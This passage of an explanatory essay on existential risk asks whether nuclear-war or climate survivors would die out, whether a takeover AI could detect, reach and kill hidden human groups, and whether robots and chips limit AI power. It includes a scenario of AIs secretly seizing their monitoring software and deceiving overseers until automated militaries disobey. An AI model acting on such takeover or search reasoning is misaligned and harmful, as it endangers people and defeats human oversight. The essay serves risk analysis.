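Both complaints can be fair. Many studies estimate what very high emissions would do to rainfall or crop yields in 2100. Far fewer examine whether a government would survive several bad harvests in a row, or what its neighbors would do if it fell. The critics are right that many high-emissions scenarios now look unlikely, but lower emissions could still bring severe warming if the climate is unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases. Neither argument shows that extinction is likely, since a neglected risk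 may still be small.

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Ord and MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view about the loss of other species, soil and forests, which could greatly weaken civilization but has no plausible direct link to human extinction. Kareiva and Carranza, whose survey he cites, see the greatest existential danger in how separate stresses combine and how people respond to them.

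### Whether the survivors would die out later

Humanity could also die out decades after a nuclear winter or climate disaster if the survivors failed to feed themselves, fought one another or caught new diseases. In a 2020 analysis, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and concluded that extinction within a generation or two would be very unlikely in all three cases.

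Part of the reasoning is that a disaster that kills people leaves many of their belongings behind. After a pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity, the survivors would have warehouses of food, tools, seeds and books, which would give them time to learn to farm or fish. Nuclear winter would be harder to survive, because billions of starving people would eat the stored food first. Survivors would then depend on places where food still grew, such as the five island nations.

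The number of separate groups matters even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that each surviving community has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 35% with ten communities and less than 1 in 37,000 with a hundred. But their fates would not be fully independent. If there were a 2% chance of something killing every community at once, the risk of extinction would be at least 2%, however many communities there were.

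Hunger, conflict and disease mostly threaten groups one by one. Famine is worst where food has run out, and it eases as the population falls to what the land can support. Fighting over food could be terrible in crowded regions, but armed groups would have little reason to cross an ocean to attack a fishing village, and would struggle to do it without fuel. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Those peoples also suffered conquest and forced labor, yet millions of their descendants are alive today. After a collapse, disease would spread more slowly because there would be no aircraft and few ships, although hungry people would be more likely to die of it.

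A second disaster is more worrying, because it could strike every group of survivors at once. If countries used only half of their nuclear weapons in the first war, they could use the rest in another. If governments were cooling the planet artificially by then, a war could also interrupt that program, and decades of suppressed warming might return within several years. ÓhÉigeartaigh's example is an asteroid that a world recovering from nuclear war would lack the resources to deflect.

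Natural disasters on that scale are very rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the long survival of humans and their close relatives to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the total risk over a 10,000-year recovery would be at most about 1.1%. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate doesn't account for how fragile modern civilization is. Survivors who had lost their ancestors' skills and lived on land damaged by war or warming might be more vulnerable than earlier humans were.

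### Where the models stop

Neither nuclear war nor climate change has a well-supported route to complete extinction. A worst-case scenario for nuclear war still leaves food for about a billion people, and RAND also judges that some people would survive. For climate change, the conclusion rests on how much cooler land would remain and how long extreme warming would take. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it unclear how plausible either is as a cause of extinction, but doesn't rule either out.

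None of this work estimates the probability of human extinction. The famine model covers about fifteen years and does not simulate births, migration or fighting. Nobody has yet run the same nuclear war scenarios through different models across the whole chain from fires to food. The National Academies recommend that several research groups do this, as climate scientists routinely do for warming. Research on extreme warming projects temperatures in detail, but it also includes very little on how governments would behave at 6 or 8 °C.

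No model therefore supports the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 used earlier for a war that leaves no survivors. The true figure could be far lower. For it to be much higher, the cooling would have to be much worse than in any of the six scenarios, or farming would have to fail in Australia, New Zealand and every other place where food still grows in the models. Fallout might contribute to such a failure, but the National Academies' review excluded it and the famine model omits it.

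## Whether an AI could find and subdue people in hiding

Unlike nuclear winter or extreme warming, which would probably leave survivors, an AI might search for the people who remained. *AI 2027* describes this search in a single clause, in which the last survivors "are mopped up by drones". Sienicki and Sienicki think an argument for extinction has to explain more than that, because a process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need "an additional mechanism to eliminate all surviving humans".

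To hunt down survivors, an AI would have to *detect* where people are, *reach* them with a machine or weapon before they moved on, and *overcome* them, killing or capturing them despite whatever protected them. If it captured everyone and kept them alive, it would have subdued humanity without causing extinction.

For any one group, the three abilities multiply:

**chance of eliminating a group in a year = chance of detecting it × chance of reaching it once detected × chance of overcoming it once reached**

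Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 80% and 90% gives 36%. If any of the three is close to zero, the group is fairly safe however good the AI is at the other two.

Finding people does not by itself harm them. The Sentinelese are known to live on a small Indian island in the Bay of Bengal, although nobody has managed to count them. The reference publisher EBSCO puts their likely number at 80 to 150. They remain isolated because India bans visits and because they drive outsiders away. An AI that had taken over would not need to obey the ban, and the islanders' bows and arrows would not stop a hostile army.

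### Who the hidden people would be

Some of the people most likely to survive already live without outside help. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 Indigenous groups that avoid contact with outsiders, 95% of them in the Amazon. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) lists 188 in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. Estimates of their total population go up to about 10,000. Some forecasters set the threshold for extinction at about 5,000 survivors, so these groups alone could exceed it.

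Outsiders may already know about an uncontacted people. About 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in the forests of Halmahera, an Indonesian island. Survival International writes that very few people outside the island had heard of them when it began a campaign for them in April 2023, but that mining companies had known about them for at least a dozen years. Someone with those companies' records would not have needed to search for them.

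Remote islanders are easy to locate because every inhabited island is on the map. Many of them farm and fish, and could continue after the supply ships stopped. About a thousand people spend the winter at Antarctic research stations. The stations' positions are published, and they rely on imported food and fuel. Merchant ships are visible on open water, but submarines are very hard to find. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own air and fresh water, so food usually limits how long it can stay on patrol. Patrols normally last about three months, although some British crews have recently stayed out for more than six.

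Other people would be in shelters. According to Fortune (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker" before releasing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He thought such a powerful technology would endanger its makers. A bunker can hide and protect people very well, but only as long as their supplies and equipment last.

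These groups differ a great deal in how visible they are and how long they could hold out. The times for stations, crews and shelters are rough:

| People | Visibility | Survival without supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated peoples who farm | Clearings and fires show from above | Indefinite |
| Isolated nomads | Few lasting traces | Indefinite |
| Remote islanders | Known locations, houses in the open | Often indefinite |
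| Polar stations | Known locations, buildings on open ice | A year or two |
| Crews of surface ships | Visible on open water | Weeks or months, longer with fishing |
| Submarine crews | Very hard to find while submerged | Three to six months |
| People in shelters | Invisible inside, but builders and owners keep records | Weeks to a few years |

Most people who can live without outside supplies need farmland, which is visible from above. Those hidden in bunkers or under the sea mostly live on stored supplies, so an AI could wait for them to come out. Nomadic hunter-gatherers are the main exception, because they clear few fields and need no deliveries. A few hundred of them may be harder for an AI to hunt down than everyone in the world's bunkers.

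### What satellites, drones and image analysis can cover

In 2026 commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of about 3 meters. A person is far too small to show up in these images. The sharpest images in common use have pixels about 30 centimeters across, so a person standing in the open would fill only a few. Photographing all the land at that resolution would take about 1,700 trillion pixels, a hundred times as many as at 3 meters. Human analysts could never look through that many images, but software can, and this is the main way AI has expanded what a search can cover.

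Satellites are much better at detecting how people change the land than at detecting the people themselves. Walker, Flinn and colleagues used public satellite data to follow the two largest isolated groups in the Amazon (*Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, 2023). One group, 500 to 1,000 Pano speakers in the Brazilian state of Acre, has cleared 460 hectares for villages and gardens since 2000. The area it clears has been growing by about 17% a year, and the researchers could see the clearings spread in three directions.

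The same researchers had much less success with its neighbors. They call the nomadic Mashco Piro "nearly impossible to track" by satellite. A village of fewer than 50 people just across the border in Peru cleared about 3 hectares in 2016 and 2017, then left no trace in the data for five years. The villagers might have died, moved or changed how they lived, and the satellite data could not show which. An AI would have the same difficulty knowing whether any survivors remained.

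Automated searches also raise false alarms. Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, trained a program that recognized all 25 known uncontacted villages. When they used it to look for new ones, it found 20 candidate clearings. They could get sharp images of eight, of which five were natural clearings and three were villages, only one of which still seemed inhabited. Researchers and officials lost track of an isolated Yanomami group for a year and a half after it left its village, until satellites located it again.

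These results are several years old, and image analysis has improved greatly since. An AI with plenty of machines could also check every false alarm, which a small university team could not. But better analysis cannot recover something that the sensor never recorded:

- **Forest.** Leaves hide people and small shelters from ordinary cameras. Some radar partly penetrates the canopy, but from orbit it is too coarse to pick out a person.
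- **Water.** Sunlight fades out within about 200 meters of the surface and most radio waves within a few meters, so navies mainly listen for submarines instead of looking for them.
- **Rock.** A few meters of rock block light, heat and nearly all radio waves, although an underground shelter usually has something on the surface, such as an entrance.

Drones can fly below the clouds and look from much closer, but small ones usually have to land within an hour, so they need bases nearby. Covering a large area would mostly require enough drones. Suppose a drone could inspect one square kilometer of forest an hour and flew for ten hours a day (these figures are invented). One drone would need more than 1,600 years to sweep the 6 million square kilometers of the Amazon rainforest, but 20,000 drones could do it in a month. The robot economy in *AI 2027* produces a million new robots a month. This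 calculation doesn't show that an AI could obtain so many machines, but if it did, the size of the forest would not protect anyone for long.

Repeated sweeps help only if the misses are due to chance, as in the earlier example of a group with a 5% chance of being discovered each year. If a group is under rock that the sensor cannot penetrate, the hundredth sweep will miss it just as the first did. More machines and more time therefore make a searcher much more likely to find people it might notice on any given day, but they help very little if its sensors cannot detect the people in hiding, unless it invents better ones.

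### A simple model of the search

A simple model can show how long a search might take. It is only an illustration, and none of its rates come from evidence. It starts with 800,000 hidden people, close to the number of survivors in Vermeer's pandemic example, and assumes that the AI finds and kills a fixed share of those remaining each year. If *N* people are hiding at the start, *p* is the share found each year and *g* is the yearly growth from births, then the expected number after *n* years is

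**N × [(1 + g) × (1 − p)]ⁿ**

The table also follows a group of 1,000 people who are much harder to find:

| Years | 800,000 people, 90% found a year | 800,000 people, 50% found a year | 1,000 people, 1% found a year | 1,000 people, 1% found a year, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 12,500 | 941 | 1,060 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 0.8 | 818 | 1,215 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 366 | 2,650 |
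| 700 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.9 | 922,000 |

At 90% a year, the expected number of survivors falls below one within six years, and at 50% it takes about 20. When the expected number is 0.8, there is still a 55% chance that at least one person is alive. Two more years at 90% would cut that chance to less than 1%.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 800,000 are hard to find. The AI still finds 89.9% of everyone in the first year, almost the same as before. But after six years, about 940 people are left, nearly all of them from the hard group. At 1% a year, finding them all would take almost 700 years. If their population also grew by 2% a year, the AI would never eliminate them, because births would outnumber the people it found. The outcome depends on the group that is hardest to find, and the average rate is almost no guide to how quickly the AI finds that group.

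Growth of 2% a year is plausible, because Walker and colleagues cite average growth of 3% to 4% a year among Amazonian peoples after contact with outsiders. To stop a group that would otherwise grow 3% a year from growing at all, an AI would have to find about 2.9% of its members every year.

The model is also less reassuring than its last column suggests, because an AI would not need a very high rate to succeed. To reduce 1,000 people to fewer than one within a century, it would have to find 6.7% of them a year, or 8.5% if their population were growing by 2% a year. Over 300 years, the period Greenblatt allows for an extinction to follow from a takeover, 4.2% a year would be enough even with that growth. The pursuit argument therefore requires an AI that can keep finding people in the most difficult terrain at a moderate rate for a century or more, but not one that sees everything.

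The model's weakest assumption is that its rates stay constant. A hidden group of 1,000 could not grow to 922,000 and stay as hard to find, because it would need far more land. In Acre, the isolated population that grew is the one satellites can easily follow. People also live in groups, so finding one person often means finding dozens.

Staying small has its own dangers. Walker and colleagues explain that an isolated band has no linked communities to rescue it after an epidemic or a bad year. A man known as Tanaru, the last of his people in the southwestern Amazon, lived alone for decades and successfully avoided outsiders, but his people died out when he died in 2022.

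### What past searches suggest

There are several historical cases of people trying to find or eliminate every member of a group. None involved an AI, and each differs in other important ways from an AI hunting survivors.

#### Hiroo Onoda

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer, kept fighting the Second World War on the Philippine island of Lubang until March 1974 because he did not believe it had ended. Search parties, leaflets and appeals from his family failed to bring him out. He gave up when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. His case suggests that a few people in rough, forested country can avoid capture for decades, even on a small island with thousands of other inhabitants.

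Onoda's case is less encouraging as evidence about survival. He began with three companions. One surrendered, and two died in shootings with soldiers or police. That is two deaths in about seventy person-years of hiding, or roughly 3% a year, compared with 1% in the model. The searches were also occasional, and many were meant to bring the men home alive. A machine force that searched every day and shot on sight would probably have been more effective. Onoda is famous because he lasted so long, and people have largely forgotten the soldiers patrols caught in the first few years.

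#### Osama bin Laden

The United States took almost ten years to find Osama bin Laden after the attacks of September 2001, although it had the best-funded intelligence services in the world. He was living in a large walled house in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, about a kilometer from the country's military academy. Analysts found the house by tracing a courier, but satellite photographs could not show who was inside. When President Obama ordered the raid in 2011, some analysts still put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 40%.

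This shows how long one person can evade excellent surveillance, but an AI that wanted everybody dead would not face much of the same difficulty. It would not have to tell one man apart from nearly 200 million other people in the country or respect a border, and survivors could not hide in crowds if the crowds were gone. An isolated band would be harder to find than bin Laden in one respect, because he kept sending messages by courier, and a group with no outside contact would have no courier to follow.

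#### The last cases of smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is strong evidence that a patient, organized search can reach almost any community on Earth, even without satellites or computers. The World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967, when more than 10 million people a year were still catching the disease. Health workers went from house to house across India and followed outbreaks through remote and war-torn regions. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

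But they had plenty of cooperation. Families wanted a cure or protection, and villagers reported cases, sometimes for a reward. Smallpox also produces an obvious rash. Polio is harder because most infected people have no symptoms. A campaign that began in 1988 cut cases by more than 99%, yet wild poliovirus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

Health workers also did not have to find every case. A virus dies out once each infected person passes it to fewer than one other person on average, and smallpox needed a new host about every two weeks. A human population would also die out if too few children survived, but a human generation lasts about 25 years. Disrupting people's lives without finding them could work in principle, but it would take far longer.

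#### The rodents of South Georgia

Rats and mice reached the sub-Antarctic island of South Georgia on ships and ate the eggs and chicks of its seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned bait over about 1,000 square kilometers. Teams then checked the island with dogs and monitoring devices, and declared it free of rodents in 2018. This is the best support for the pursuit argument, because a small team with a few helicopters removed every member of two mammal species from a large, mountainous island without locating each animal. An attack that covers a whole area makes it unnecessary to find individuals, as in the side-effects argument, where the area is the whole planet.

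The Earth's land surface is more than 100,000 times the area treated on South Georgia, so an AI would need a far larger operation. Unlike people, the rats could not understand what was killing them or warn each other. Similar campaigns can also fail if only a few animals survive. On Henderson Island in the Pacific, bait killed well over 99% of the rats in 2011, but a few dozen survived and the population recovered.

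#### The Australian campaign against emus

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argues that intelligence does not guarantee victory over less intelligent creatures. In the 1930s, Australia sent troops with machine guns against emus. The birds, as he tells it, "dispersed, and melted into the landscape", and won the war. He jokes that they used guerrilla tactics, but he is serious that a group with better weapons and far more intelligence can still fail against animals that scatter.

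The real campaign consisted of an officer and two soldiers, who in November 1932 took two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to a farming district in Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were eating the wheat. The birds split into small groups and ran, and a gun mounted on a truck could not keep up with them on rough ground. By December the officer claimed 986 kills, about 5% of the flock. The episode does support Cegłowski's point that scattering works against a few hunters with clumsy weapons.

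The Emu War does not show that scattering works against a persistent effort. In 1934 the authorities paid farmers a bounty for dead emus, and farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months. On King Island, Kangaroo Island and Tasmania, emus had disappeared by the middle of the nineteenth century, after settlers hunted them and changed the land. The mainland birds survived because they had a continent to live on and because nobody was trying to kill all of them. The army wanted to protect wheat, and farmers found that fences worked better. An AI with as little interest in exterminating people as Australia had in exterminating emus would probably leave many alive, but that concerns its motive, not its ability to find them.

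### When the search would succeed and when it would fail

The cases suggest that several conditions would have to hold together. The AI would need uncontested control for decades or longer, with machines that could repair and power themselves after human workers had gone. It would have to search every kind of terrain, including places where today's sensors fail. Above all, it would need to find members of the hardest group to locate much faster than that group grew, and to keep trying. Under these conditions, *AI 2027*'s brief account of the ending is plausible, though hunting down the survivors would probably take years or decades, not days.

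People who depend on stored food would be easier to subdue, because the AI would only need to control the places where they could get more. A submarine crew that no sensor could find would still have to come ashore within months, and someone in a well-stocked bunker might last a few years.

Subduing a group would probably be easier for the AI than finding or reaching it. A forest band could do little against armed drones, and outsiders have often destroyed isolated peoples without intending to. Survival International reports that disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. A deep shelter or an armed submarine would be harder to defeat, but its occupants would eventually run out of supplies.

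Survivors would have a much better chance if some of them still had technology comparable to the AI's. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defenses could hold if local people or AIs outside the attacker's control run physical security, the attacker cannot hack all those defenses at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He admits that protection against disease would not stop tiny killer drones, but he thinks such drones could not win suddenly and that people could build similar defenses against them. He also argues that even a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

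Buterin's argument applies to societies that still have factories, sensors and AI systems of their own. It gives good reason to doubt that an AI could easily reach the stage of hunting down scattered survivors. But a few hundred people in a forest would have none of these defenses, so the argument gives little reason to think they would survive if the rest of humanity had already lost.

The search would fail if the AI stopped early, if its machines broke down faster than it could replace them, or if some group stayed very hard to detect while having enough children to replace its dead. The AI might stop early because it had no evidence that anyone was left. After the last natural case of smallpox, health workers kept looking for two more years before declaring the disease gone, even with worldwide help. An AI would have to decide how long to keep searching an apparently empty forest, and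 each further year would use resources for a smaller chance of finding anyone.

People who escaped in this way might never recover. If they began to rebuild, their farms, towns and factories would make them visible and, as *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* implies, could give the AI a reason to act against them. A group could then survive for centuries only by staying small and poor. If the AI never lost control, this would be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction.

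## Whether AI is limited by material power

An AI that searched forests and islands for survivors would need huge numbers of machines that kept working after its human workers were gone. Some people doubt that an AI could get that far, because even if it designed an excellent drone, someone would still have to mine the metal, make the parts and charge the battery. People now do this work or look after the machines that do it, so an AI that killed them would soon stop working.

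### What an AI needs from people

Electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas power stations need fuel deliveries and maintenance, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the grid around them fails. This is why RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to be able to operate without people. A small data center with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, but its chips would gradually break. If a tenth of them failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would be left after seven years.

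Replacing the chips would be especially difficult. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The machines that print the finest patterns on them all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. TSMC and ASML each employ tens of thousands of people. An AI that seized a chip factory but lost the engineers who service the equipment might not be able to keep the factory running for long.

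In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical version of the argument. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and technology. To keep AI from gaining that kind of power, they suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. The AI Futures Project argues that such controls would not be enough without also making sure that the AI has the right goals.

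The same history is also a reason for concern, because people with ordinary brains eventually built power stations and chip factories. An AI would not have to begin with stone tools, since it could read most of what people have written. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit, so it is never written down, and a chip factory probably has more such knowledge than most workplaces.

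Sienicki and Sienicki agree that intelligence alone is not enough. They think an AI's effective power depends not only on its cognitive ability but also on how much it does without supervision, what resources it can use, what decisions people let it make, and how well it coordinates with other systems. They think an AI could be dangerous without all of these. A fairly limited system could have large effects if it were used everywhere or made critical decisions.

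Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar answer to the objection that AI has no body. An AI can act on the world through software, organizations and people who follow its advice, as well as through robots. They cite experiments in which language models chose and used software tools, but caution that this does not show that AI could reliably run critical infrastructure.

People can also come to depend on an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that has the legal right to switch off an AI and physical access to the machines, but no other way to do the AI's work. If hospitals, banks and power grids all relied on the same system, turning it off could cause a disaster. Controlling electricity and chips gives people power over an AI only if they are willing to cut off the supply.

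### Millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being much smarter than people. It would only have to be numerous enough. He assumes that the first AI able to do roughly any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, although he uses values that differ from her central estimates. Once training was finished, the developer could use the same amount of computation to run copies:

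**10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work**

That would be enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

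Karnofsky compares AIs with a large, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about such attackers even though they could not touch anything on Earth. He grants that AIs would have a harder time because people could switch off their servers. But he expects AIs in such large numbers to find a way to protect their hardware, especially if they were cooperating around the world and people had already given them control of robots and weapons.

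The copies would take up a lot of physical space and energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, gives the figures needed to work out how much. A current server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at its peak and uses about 12 kilowatts. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. Running 300 million copies at once would take:

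| Requirement | At 10¹⁴ operations per second per copy | At 10¹⁵ operations per second per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 million | 10 million |
| Electricity | 12 gigawatts | 120 gigawatts |
| Cost | $425 billion | $4.25 trillion |

The second column uses Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run a copy. The largest AI data centers now use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even if each copy used the lower amount of power, Karnofsky's population would fill about twelve such data centers, which would be easy to find and disconnect from the grid.

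The calculation also assumes a very large amount of training. At the same peak speed, a one-gigawatt data center would need almost 13 years to perform 10³⁰ operations, so nobody has trained a system on that scale. A human-level AI that needed only a hundredth as much training could arrive much sooner, but the same calculation would then give about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. That would still be a very large research staff, but far smaller than the population of a large country.

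Karnofsky's calculation is a good response to the claim that only a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity. It is less effective against the argument that AI lacks material power, because 300 million AIs running in data centers would still depend on people for every replacement part, at least until they had robots to do the work.

### Letting people build the machines

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how AIs could turn intelligence into physical force. Shulman accepted much of the material-power argument. He said people could still destroy the AIs' servers until the AIs either had infrastructure that did not need humans or had gained control of human society.

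He expects AIs in this position to begin with work that needs a lot of knowledge and very little equipment. Better software, for example, improves every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only after a factory has made new chips. Breaking into computer systems also depends mainly on skill.

AIs could also pay people to do physical work. Patel objected that banking involves paperwork, delays and people who have to appear in person. Shulman agreed that AIs could not build an army the size of a country's by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He thought money would mainly help them take other steps.

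The slowest route to takeover may be the hardest to prevent. If AIs secretly gained control of the software meant to monitor them, they could keep behaving well and wait. Meanwhile, companies would build more chip factories and robots for profit, and governments would automate their armies because they did not trust one another. The takeover might then consist of a largely automated military disobeying an order from its government.

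In this scenario, people supply the material power themselves, which makes it a much stronger reply than one in which an AI has to build an industry in secret. But the AIs must cooperate with one another and deceive everyone until the construction is finished. Shulman assumes for the sake of the scenario that all the AIs take part. A single loyal system that could inspect the others might expose the plan while people could still cut the power.

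The AI would also have to wait until robots could replace people. How long that would take depends on how advanced robotics is now and how quickly factories can expand.

### What robots can do now

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). They installed more than 600,000 that year. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Asian countries accounted for 74% of new industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025).

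Most factory work still involves people. The International Federation of Robotics reports a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 factory employees, or about one robot for every 66 employees. Singapore, which has the second-highest density, has 873, or one for every 11 or 12.

Industrial arms are strong and precise, but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Newer systems that learn from recordings of people can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Companies have begun to use humanoid robots outside the laboratory. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says these robots will have to match existing machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, and will need human-level dexterity to fill gaps in the workforce.

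Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
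| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Growth in the number of humanoid robots can mislead, because there are so few that doubling the number is relatively easy. Denain and Rivière also write that most humanoids can't do much useful work, and that customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Drones already exist in large numbers, but a drone that can search a forest for people can't repair a power station.

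Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and manufacturers had almost unlimited money. Building a factory would take 6–9 months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would next run short of precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year.

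Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand began at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5–10 million. The million robots a month in *AI 2027*, or 12 million a year, is slightly above that range. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

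People would still do much of the work during this expansion. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would take about 40,000 construction workers, plus 40,000–120,000 people to run the factories. This excludes the miners, truck drivers and engineers who supply the factories.

### How fast automated industry could double

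Once robots can build robots, the number of human workers no longer limits how fast the economy can grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output in about a year, even without any new technology beyond AI that can do human work and the robots it controls.

He starts with US government tables that show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers buy ore and electricity, for example, and machine makers buy steel. He adds how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put everything it produced into making more of itself. For a growth rate *r*, the doubling time is

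**doubling time = 0.693 ÷ *r***

In Binder's technical series, an economy whose factories run as hard as they might in a national emergency grows at a rate of 0.788 per year, doubling about every ten and a half months. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double about every 20 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because new factories need workers. An automated economy could build robots to do that work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

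Growth would be slower at first. Today's industries make a lot of consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Other researchers who assume full automation have reached similar estimates, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought in 2025. The estimates are not entirely independent, because Davidson commented on Binder's work and Karnofsky started the project that led to it.

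Some historical evidence suggests that physical production can grow this fast. Denain and Rivière report that US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year after the country mobilized for the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But fighter planes are only one product, and the country had turned its whole economy towards the war, even converting car factories to make military vehicles. Synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing industry, took four years to build up even with enormous public spending.

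Suppose manufacturers had built 1 million robots able to do most manual work, which no robot can do today. Reaching 8 billion, about one for every person alive, would take 13 doublings, because 2¹³ is 8,192. That would take 13 years at one doubling a year, or 65 years at one every five years. The table also includes smaller robot workforces and an eight-year doubling time, the rate implied by the 9% growth in industrial robots in 2025.

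| Robots needed | Doublings from 1 million | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.3 | 3 years | 17 years | 27 years |
| 100 million | 6.6 | 7 years | 33 years | 53 years |
| 1 billion | 10 | 10 years | 50 years | 80 years |
| 8 billion | 13 | 13 years | 65 years | 104 years |

To do without people, an AI would need enough robots to run its own mines, power stations and factories. Nobody knows how many that is, but it would be fewer than 8 billion, because a robot working around the clock works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, and an AI would not have to make clothes or run schools. If the number is far below 8 billion, an AI could do without people much sooner.

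The growth rate makes more difference than the starting point. Starting with the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, if they were capable, would add six doublings. Those would take six years at one doubling a year, but 30 years at one every five years.

### Why growth could be slower

Binder's result is a maximum for an economy that is already automated, not a forecast. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A reader who reposted it on an online forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood".

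The assumption most open to doubt is that AI able to do human cognitive work could soon do physical work too. Binder argues that a system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs already require real-time control and an understanding of how objects move. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect a delay. In a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can kill people, which forced developers to expand their tests slowly.

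That delay depends partly on who controls the robots. A company has to test a robot carefully before letting it work near people. An AI that did not care about accidents could let robots learn by trial and error in an empty factory, although it would still have to replace whatever they broke.

Chips may be a harder problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be difficult, because the industry is complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that more spending could compensate for long delays. But he had not investigated chips in detail, and conceded that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry.

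An industry can account for a small share of total spending and still be hard to replace. ASML's machines are a tiny part of the world economy, but no other company makes anything equivalent. If production of these machines could double only every three years, the supply of the most advanced chips might soon be unable to grow any faster. Another commenter pointed out that it might be much easier for factories to make more of the older kinds of chip. Robots could use older chips for some tasks, so a shortage of advanced chips would not necessarily stop the rest of the economy from growing.

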